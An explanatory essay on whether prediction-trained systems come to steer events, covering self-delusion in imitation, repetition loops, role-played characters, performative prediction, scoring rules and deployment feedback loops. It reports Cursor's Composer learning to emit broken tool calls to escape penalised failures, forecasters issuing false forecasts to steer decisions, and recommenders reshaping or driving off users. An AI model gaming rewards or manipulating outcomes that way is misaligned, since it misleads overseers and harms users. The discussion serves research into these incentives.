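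In the two-symbol texts described earlier, the second symbol is certain only when the first is 0. A model that has learned the true probabilities starts half of its own texts with 0. Its texts have an average surprisal of 1.04 nats, the same as the texts it learned from. A model that always predicted and wrote 0 would have zero surprisal, but nothing in the process pushes the model toward this.

### Observing a choice and making one

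Someone who watches an expert open a box learns something about what the expert knows, while a person who opens one at random learns nothing about the contents until they look inside. Training only on prediction does not teach a model to distinguish these cases, because somebody else made all the choices in its training data.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give an example in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with each box equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. The model predicts the expert as well as the records allow. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it gives the prize a probability of 1.

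Now the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. In every record it learned from, opening box 1 meant that the prize was there. Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, although the box it picked will contain the frog half the time. It would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

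Their remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no information about what was already the case. Causal inference writes this as do(opens 1). The probability that the expert would have opened box 1 then drops out of the calculation:

P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = ½/(½ + ½) = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain sends its sensory areas a copy of each motor command, so that it doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events.

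Seeing the results of its actions does not always correct the model's delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model imitates the expert, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But the model also treats its own pull as the expert's choice, which multiplies those odds by six. The probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after a loss. If it treated the pull as an intervention, that probability would fall to 0.08.

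A model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm in only one of three twenty-round runs. In another run, it pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times and won five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it found the best arm in all three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but the calculation explains the difference.

Training can include the remedy. The model makes its own choice, an expert shows what they would have done in the same situation, and the loss measures how well the model predicted the expert. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices. A fixed collection of text, however large, can't do this, because once the model departs from what the author wrote, the rest of the text no longer shows what would have followed.

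Another remedy is to train the model further on the results of its own choices. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a game in which the player tries to open a padlock with fifteen switches. The model could learn the correct positions of ten switches, but only the experts it learned from knew the other five. After training on the experts' games, it was far too confident that its own choices would open the lock. The researchers then trained it on its own games, including the failures. It learned that its choices were guesses, and the divergence between its predictions and the true odds fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but it found the right code hardly more often (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%).

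### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Douglas and colleagues give a similar example for language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper may pick the name "Maxwell" at random. The name is then part of the text the model predicts from, and people who name an author usually know who it is, so the model tends to keep treating Maxwell as the author. Ortega and colleagues expect such delusions to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, for example by including the paper's title page.

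A model's own output can also mislead it about how competent the speaker is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. If a model made independent mistakes on 1% of steps, half of its attempts would contain a mistake after 69 steps. But the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct, showed this effect.

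Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were producing the most likely continuation, since a speaker who has often been wrong will probably be wrong again. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Either the training weakened their tendency to continue the pattern of the earlier text, or working out each answer without referring to the earlier ones helped.

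Later results also vary between models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each problem with and without wrong answers in their own earlier turns. With two wrong answers, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem had almost no relation to its accuracy without them (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

### Repetition loops as a kind of dark room

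The closest thing to a dark room in text is a repetition loop, in which a model writes the same passage over and over. Loops are most common when the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences by hand and measured how a model's predictions changed. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off, even for sentences made of random words. Yet in the human text the model learned from, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned copying as a shortcut. Names and set phrases recur in ordinary text, so copying is often a good prediction.

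The effect persists in newer models. Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, using up to 200 repetitions. Even in the model with the weakest effect, the typical token ended with a probability of about 0.9975, or a surprisal of 0.0025 nats, which leaves almost no prediction error.

Models can also start loops because they have learned a task imperfectly. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that reason at length before answering, using a low temperature, which strongly favours the most probable tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4%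 for the larger model it had learned to imitate.

Pipis and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves because they spread probability over several options at difficult steps. Suppose that in the training data, the right next step has a probability of 0.7 and going back to the start has 0.3. A model that can't tell the right step from four others splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each of the five 0.14. Going back is now the most probable option, so a program that always takes the most probable option keeps going back. Small networks trained on a path-finding puzzle got stuck this way. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) similarly describes repetition as a fallback for uncertain models, especially smaller ones.

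Ordinary sampling mostly avoids loops because every draw offers a way out. For example, suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95 of repeating:

| How the program picks tokens | Chance of one more copy | Chance of three more copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most probable | 1 | 1 |
| Top-p sampling at 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.36 | 0.05 |

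Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. When p is 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.95 is the only candidate. In Chen and Wang's tests, this setting made leaving the loop impossible in 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, while ordinary sampling never made it impossible. Xu and colleagues add that sampled sentences are less probable to begin with, which makes them less prone to repeat.

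A model can stay in a loop even when sampling allows every token, because the tokens that would end the loop may be too unlikely. Chen and Wang asked models for structured text such as tables and lists, and sampled at a moderately low temperature without discarding any tokens. One model looped until it reached the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts, and another did so in 40. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the counts fell to 24 and 0.

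The dark room is only an analogy. An agent that minimizes prediction error would enter the room because its later errors would be smaller there, but a program that takes the most probable token doesn't consider how predictable later tokens will be. Suppose that 51% of the two-symbol texts had begun with 1. The program would then always write 1 first, although the second symbol would be a coin toss, and the total surprisal would be 1.37 nats. Starting with 0 would have made the second symbol certain and kept the total to 0.71 nats. The loops come from a rule for picking tokens, combined with the model's tendency to copy and its errors in learning. Good prediction doesn't require loops. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to make repeated sentences less probable, it looped less and predicted ordinary text no worse.

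### Characters with goals

A base model that doesn't seek predictable text can still produce text in which speakers want things, because its training text is full of such speakers. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that this text describes actions together with their consequences. By learning to predict it, a model can therefore learn how people choose and what their choices lead to.

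*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the base model and the program that samples from it, and the simulacra are the characters it produces. A physics simulation can likewise contain a mouse looking for cheese or a rock rolling downhill, but the laws of physics have no goals of their own.

The model doesn't have to settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the model is supposed to think of an object and a person tries to guess it. The model can play without choosing an object, by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the person asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point, it may name a different one each time. A model that writes private notes before answering could record its choice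 there. Similarly, many characters may fit the beginning of a conversation, and each new line rules some out.

The model again treats its own words as evidence, this time about who is speaking. In the example with the boxes this was a mistake, because the prize was already in one of them, but an invented speaker has no hidden facts for the model to get wrong. If the model happens to write a rude first line, predicting more rudeness keeps the character consistent. Treating its own words as evidence can therefore mislead a model about the world and also help it sustain a character with steady aims.

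Those aims change with the text. In a story, a capable model will write strong moves for a chess player determined to win and bad moves for a father letting his daughter win, so these aims belong to the characters. Anthropic similarly describes the assistant that a base model plays before any further training as pure roleplay.

Shanahan and colleagues go further, claiming that the simulator has no agency or goals of its own. This fits what pretraining rewards, but the characters, though varied, could all share a slight bias. Their claim is also about base models, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning may blur the line between simulator and character.

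### Characters with tools

A character in a model's text can affect the world if a program carries out the character's actions. Suppose a program lets a base model read a greenhouse thermometer and operate a heater. In the text, Ana is a gardener who keeps orchids at 21 °C, and the thermometer reads 15 °C. The most likely continuation is that Ana turns on the heater. The program then turns on the real heater and adds the next reading to the text. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops and Ana turns the heater on again. If the text includes a note that an electrician has swapped the heater's switches, a capable model will have Ana use the other switch.

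This system passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. It also pursues a goal in the stronger sense, since it brings the greenhouse back to 21 degrees despite disturbances. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) observes that such a loop can work as a controller even though each model call is still next-token prediction.

But the heater in this loop comes on because a gardener like Ana would turn it on, not because of the model's prediction error. The model may have fully expected a reading of 15 on a winter night. The description of Ana supplies the firm, specific target that prediction alone lacks. If the text had introduced a rival who wanted to ruin the orchids, the same model would have left the heater off.

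The consequences are real whether the aim belongs to the character or to the model. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has been tricked into sending real money to a real bank account will take little comfort from learning that the model was only playing a role. They are more worried about a base model with unrestricted internet access that plays a character trying to survive.

Such characters may pursue their aims badly, because the model bases its predictions of their later behaviour on the people it learned from. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round card game. Playing a diamond in every round always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The model has learned from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. When the model has to play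 as a winner would, it therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. But when it does, it plays two more diamonds and wins, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best possible play. Retraining adds a selection step that generation lacks, but this step selects for winning rather than for low prediction error.

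## When a prediction changes what it predicts

A language model's training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, but many forecasts change the events they are about. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to suffer a run, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and start one. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. The bank forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning it turns out accurate because somebody made it, whereas the traffic forecast makes itself inaccurate.

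Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist. If an event's probability changes without jumps as the published forecast changes, a graph of one against the other must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast at that point, called a fixed point, is accurate even after people have read it. There can be several fixed points, though, and the argument doesn't show which one a forecaster will reach.

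### Two ways to lower the loss

When data depend on the predictor, the predictor's parameters θ enter the loss twice:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one piece of data, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient into ∇₁L + ∇₂L. The first term measures how the loss changes as θ changes the predictions, with the data held fixed, and the second measures how it changes as θ changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first mechanism learning and the second steering.

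A single forecast shows both parts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run this year, and the true probability, once people have read the forecast, is f(p). The average loss in nats is

L(p) = −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)

and where f is smooth, its slope is

dL/dp = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln((1 − p)/p)

The first term pushes the forecast towards the true probability and is zero when the two are equal. The second term is the forecast's effect on the probability of a run, multiplied by that probability's effect on the loss.

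Suppose readers ignore any forecast below 0.3, and bank runs then happen 5% of the time. A forecast of 0.3 or more frightens enough depositors that runs happen 60% of the time.

| Published forecast | How often runs happen | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.29 | 5% | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.20 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.6 are both self-fulfilling. The forecast of 0.29 is badly wrong, but it has a lower loss than the accurate forecast of 0.6, because rare runs are easier to predict than common ones.

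*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analysed what developers usually do when their data shift. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model as if those data were fixed, and repeat. This retraining follows only the first part of the gradient. A newspaper that starts at 0.5 sees runs 60% of the time, publishes 0.6, and has no reason to change its forecast again. On the data it has collected, a forecast of 0.05 would have a loss of 1.82 nats, compared with 0.67 for a forecast of 0.6. If the newspaper published 0.05, however, runs would become rare and the loss would fall to 0.20. A system that optimized through the world would pick 0.05, because it would compare forecasts by their loss after readers had reacted.

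Following both parts of the gradient in small steps would not lead a system to 0.05 here. Readers react only at the threshold of 0.3, so f′ is zero at 0.5 and 0.6, and the second term disappears. The system would have to try distant forecasts or have a model of how readers react.

### Where retraining settles

When people react smoothly, the two kinds of optimization still reach different results. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and each 0.1 increase in the forecast raises that chance by 0.02. Retraining produces forecasts of 0.7, 0.74, 0.748 and so on, and settles at 0.75, where the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The average squared error there is 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 lowers the error to 0.183, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The error falls because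 the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data change little enough in response to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. If the data change more, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, like a navigation app that keeps sending every driver to whichever road was last empty. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is, or when finding a stable single model would take too much computation.

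Retraining can settle even when a model's predictions strongly influence the outcome. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions. Suppose a video's quality is worth 1 minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds 2 more through promotion. Starting from 5 minutes, retraining without a penalty raises the prediction to 11, then 23, and so on without limit. A penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 5, the predictions run 5, 2.2, 1.08 and settle at ⅓. A video worth 2 minutes settles at ⅔, so the predictions rank videos by quality, though they are far too low (people watch the first video for 1⅔ minutes). Hardt proves that the penalty works however large the model's influence is compared with the quality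 signal. In this setting, the retrained predictions come to reflect the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which may or may not be easy to predict.

Retraining can therefore change the world a great deal without selecting predictions because of the changes they cause. If the newspaper had started at 0.2 instead of 0.5, it would have settled at 0.05, and the bank would have been safer by luck.

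A predictor can become more accurate without learning anything if its predictions change people's behaviour. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two, while an AI system predicted their choice. The system made the same prediction every time, but nobody told the participants this. Its accuracy rose as people changed their behaviour when it always predicted two boxes, but stayed roughly constant when it always predicted one. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might have concluded that the system was learning.

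Izzo and colleagues regard settling at stable points as a shortcoming of retraining, because the loss at those points can be far above the lowest achievable. They propose an algorithm that also estimates the second part of the gradient, using a record of how the data changed after each earlier version of the model. The need for this extra step is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't follow the second part by accident.

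### How a predictor could come to steer

Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is the best-known informal statement of the worry. It is about whether a machine built only to make accurate predictions would come to favour self-fulfilling predictions that make the world more predictable. The obvious reply is that ordinary training contains no term that would teach it to do so.

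Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, identifies four ways around this reply:

- The model may search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among models, such as competition within a population or between companies.
- A model trained only on historical data may later find itself in a situation where it knows that its predictions affect the outcome, and may generalize by seeking a good score.
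- Developers may build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradients.

The first and third depend on what a trained model has learned to aim for, which can't be determined from a low loss on historical data. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* adds that a predictor with only a rough model of itself might make self-fulfilling prophecies if it believed that extremely accurate predictors exist. That belief could lead it to expect announced predictions to come true, but it would need another reason to prefer predictions that make the world easier to predict.

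The route through selection needs no assumption about a model's aims, and researchers can test it directly.

### The 2020 tests

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built such tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0. The best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step.

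Each number has a variance of 1, so predicting 0 for both gives an expected summed squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts just above 0.5 for the first number has an expected error of about 1 + 0.25 on that number and 0 on the second, or about 1.25 in total. Gradient descent doesn't arrive at this strategy, because each step only compares the predictions with the numbers that have just appeared, which moves both predictions back to 0.

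The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes their learning rates. Each learner still learned by gradient descent on the same loss, but learners in large populations often ended up predicting more than 0.5. With a high learning rate, a learner's predictions change sharply after every example, so in a large population some learners will land above 0.5 by chance. Those learners then make smaller errors, so selection copies them. The failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of selection.

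The second test was the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, which a learner plays against its past and future selves. The rewards were:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Plain learners defected, which always earns ½ more at the current step. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, even when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward. A learner that starts defecting among cooperators earns ½ once and then −½ at every later step, while the cooperators earn 0, so selection tends to remove the defector.

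A learner can also fail when it is not part of a population. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each move, and here the researchers set it to ignore all rewards after that one. If the previous move were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But the learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can bring the two estimates close enough for cooperation to persist, as it did in 10 of 30 runs. In longer trials, cooperation lasted for 50,000 steps.

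This result shows less than the one for populations. It appeared only when the researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative state. Otherwise the learner always learned to defect. The result also came from confusing correlation with causation, much as a model does when it takes its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is.

The researchers simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article to see what selection might do in a more realistic setting. The recommender predicts which article a user will click and puts it at the top of the page. Seeing an article there makes the user more interested in its topic and makes users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how interested they were. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning users' interests better, changing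 those interests, or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users drifted faster, and users' interests drifted both faster and further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Population-based training increased the drift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones, which suggests that a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from changing its users.

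The proposed remedy rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the two simple tests, this made learners behave much like plain ones, and it completely prevented the failures in Q-learning. But populations of ten with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, rotation did not clearly change the drift. The researchers think it is unsuitable there because the copies become increasingly different, and a learner needs different predictions in each.

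These worlds are deliberately simple, and steering in them is easy and quickly rewarded, so the results don't show how often systems would learn to steer in practice. They do show that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a system learns to steer. A company selects in a similar way if it tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever is most accurate after users have adapted, even if every version was trained only to predict clicks.

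### Scoring rules for forecasts that affect events

If steering comes from how people score forecasts, a better scoring rule might remove it. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score, which is the negative of the loss used to train language models, is proper. But this guarantee usually assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when forecasters can influence the outcome of a yes-or-no question, proper rules can reward them for manipulating it.

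At an accurate forecast, the first term in the slope of the newspaper's loss is zero, so only the second remains. Unless the forecast is exactly ½ or changing it slightly would not affect the outcome's probability, a small shift away from the truth will therefore lower the loss. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

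They also describe a bank run in which readers react smoothly:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. But the best forecast under the logarithmic score is about 0.97, which causes a run 94% of the time. Its loss is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.33 at either 0.1 or 0.9. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore make a run very likely and overstate its probability.

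To estimate how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and a quadratic scoring rule. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. Each world's reaction to the forecast was linear and randomly chosen, so this is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p when p is the true probability. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the error of the best forecast:

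p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

If G is the exponential function e^(Kp), the last factor is 1/K. With K = 100, the error is at most 0.01 as long as f′ is no greater than 1. But the rule then penalizes the same small error about 17 million times as much near ⅔ as near ½, so a forecaster has almost no incentive to be careful about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this kind of imbalance. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

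Honest forecasters may also prefer some fixed points to others. The exponential rule gives higher scores to higher forecasts, so in the bank example it favours a forecast near 0.9, which makes a run likely. The mirror-image rule, e^(−Kp), favours a forecast near 0.1, which makes a run unlikely. Whoever chooses the rule therefore influences whether the bank fails, perhaps without realizing it.

Retraining treats the outcome's probability as fixed while it improves the forecast. Izzo and colleagues want to overcome this feature, but Oesterheld and colleagues see it as an advantage. When retraining settles, it reaches a fixed point where the forecast is honest. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it started, not on which has the lowest loss. This removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but retraining can still settle on a harmful fixed point.

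### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen after each possible action. The forecast can then affect the outcome only through the choice of action, but the forecaster can still influence that choice. Hudson takes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, in which a decision maker wants to choose whichever of two plans is more likely to make a project succeed. The first plan succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the first plan, and the forecaster's average loss is 0.69 nats. If the forecaster falsely gives the first plan a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the average loss falls to 0.56. The false forecast adds nothing to the loss because nobody tries the first plan.

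Hudson's solution is to score each predictor relative to another that answers the same questions. A plan with a predictable result is equally easy for both to forecast, so neither gains an advantage by steering the decision maker towards it. Hudson proves that, with at least two predictors that know the true probabilities, the decision maker can then find the best action by trusting the most favourable forecast for each action. Any symmetric scoring rule with the same guarantee must also be zero-sum, with one predictor's gain always another's loss, so an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise unless someone designs it.

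A small experiment by Hudson supports the theory. He trained networks to predict the results of eight possible actions and deliberately let the gradient pass through a simulated decision maker's choice. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their forecasts across all eight actions got worse overall. The decision maker's results also stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts' accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

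Hudson then retrained networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Cutting the gradient through the decision, which amounts to training on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training reduced it faster and further when it compared two different predictions from the same network. Real decision makers rarely give a learner a gradient through their decisions, so the experiment is better evidence about how to remove manipulation than about how often it would appear.

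## Whether language models close the loop across generations

A language model can't influence the text it is trained on, but people post its answers online, quote them and act on them, and some of the results end up in the data used to train its successors. A series of models can therefore form a feedback loop, even though no single training run contains one.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that this feedback could turn language models into active inference agents. Their argument has four steps:

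1. A model's outputs change the world, including the text on the internet.
2. Later models learn from text that contains those changes.
3. Developers will make this loop faster and pass more data through it, because they can sell models that adapt quickly and act independently.
4. As the loop tightens, models will learn to change the world so that it matches their predictions.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first step by listing ways in which a model's outputs affect the world. People put them on web pages, carry out plans that a model wrote, connect models to other software, and pick up ideas from chatbots. On this view, each token a language model writes to a user is already a tiny action, but the model mostly lacks a way to perceive the results. In 2023, developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what the old model had done reached the new one. They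 add that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish. A companion essay, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, labels it speculative and gives the example of a model explaining a mathematical formula. Suppose some computation inside the model produces an excellent explanation, which many users learn and which spreads to papers and blogs. If the next model has or discovers the same computation, training will reinforce it because it helps predict those papers and blogs. The essay concludes that training can select computations that have shifted written text toward what they produce. It adds that this can happen without the model having wants, intentions or goals.

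### The three routes in late 2026

Kulveit and colleagues expected deployment to feed back into training by three routes. In the first, a model's published outputs end up in the next model's training data. In the second, developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users. In the third, continuous learning, outputs and users' responses update the model directly. From the first route to the third, the loop runs faster, successive models share more of their parameters, and interactions make up more of the data.

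*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes leading models as training increasingly on their own outputs, which is the first route. It is harder to tell how much model-written text gets into training data by accident. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies gave no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains such text. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit mentioned as an indirect sign that models from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT, as one would expect if they had learned about language models from the internet.

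Composer, a programming model from Cursor, combines the second and third routes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users kept the retrained model's code edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A five-hour loop is more than a thousand times faster than yearly retraining, and almost all the data come from the version that the company is about to update.

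As of early 2026, the best-known chatbots had not gone this far. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that the parameters of leading models stay frozen after release, so praising a chatbot doesn't change it. A developer can still save the conversation and train a later version on it, which is the second route. Freezing protects a model from users who would teach it to be racist, and from well-meaning users whose many small corrections would make it forget its earlier training.

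But frozen models also go out of date. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a programming model trained in January has no information about software released in March, and it repeats mistakes its users have corrected a hundred times. Researchers are working on the obstacles, and in October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a new way for language models to retain knowledge during continual learning.

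Composer also shows that a fast loop doesn't necessarily select for low prediction error. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which the model called a tool, such as a file reader, incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It didn't need foresight to learn this. If training lowers the probability of failed attempts with valid calls and ignores attempts with broken ones, the broken ones become more probable. Composer's outputs affected which data it was trained on, as predicted in the 2023 argument, but it learned this behavior because of a reward. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

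If developers instead trained a model only to predict saved conversations, it would learn to give good and bad answers about as often as they occurred. To favour the good ones, the developers would have to filter or score the answers, and how they did so would determine which answers the loop selects.

### What retraining keeps

The essay is right that training would reinforce the computation behind a popular explanation, but this happens because the explanation is in the new data, whatever put it there. A competitor's model, which had no part in spreading the explanation, would learn it just as well. Training also doesn't compare the explanation with others that would have made people's writing easier to predict. Retraining can therefore settle on a self-fulfilling pattern, as it can with forecasts of bank runs, without searching for the pattern with the lowest error.

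Whether a pattern survives depends on what people do with it. Suppose a formula has two explanations, A and B. People who have never used a model give each explanation half the time, but a model happens to give A 80% of the time. In each new round of training, half of the texts about the formula are written by the latest model and half by people.

| How people choose an explanation | Share of A in successive models |
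| --- | --- |
| They ignore the model | 80%, 65%, 58%, falling towards 50% |
| They repeat A and B as often as the model gives them | stays at 80% |
| They do the same, but repeat A twice as readily as B | 80%, 84%, 88%, rising towards 100% |

In the first case, people's writing pulls the model back. In the second, the accident becomes permanent, as it would have if the model had started at 20%. Only the third case involves selection. There, A would take over even from 20%, and later models would switch to B if readers came to prefer it. In this case the chain of models and readers adapts to the consequences of what the models write, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, even if no single model in it does.

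The part of the 2023 argument that holds up best is that a model's habits have an advantage in the next round of training if people copy them. But this favors whatever people like to copy, which may make text harder to predict. If people copied habit A more than habit B, A would spread more even if it came in many variations and B always came in the same few words. Jokes and proverbs spread in much the same way without any language model.

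Kulveit and colleagues also predict that tighter loops will make models more self-aware. They imagine a person who sees only the feeds of dozens of security cameras and must work out which figure on the screens is them. The quickest way is to wave a hand. Filan replied that the person could also look for a desk with all the monitors on it, so acting helps but isn't necessary.

Training on model-written text rewards a model for recognizing such text, because identifying the source of a text helps to predict it. This makes one of the exceptions discussed earlier more plausible, in which a model steers only when it is reading its own output. But recognizing its own output does not push a model to make that output more predictable.

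### Selection that would favour predictable text

Retraining would push models towards a more predictable world if a selection process also favoured those with lower error on data they had helped to produce. In the two-symbol texts, the second symbol is certain only after a 0. Suppose two lineages of models each learn from their own output, and by chance one now begins 60% of its texts with 0 and the other 40%. Their average surprisals are 0.95 and 1.09 nats per text, respectively. Retraining alone changes these shares only by chance. But if a developer keeps the lineage with the lower error, makes several copies, lets their shares drift apart and keeps repeating the process, almost all the texts will eventually begin with 0.

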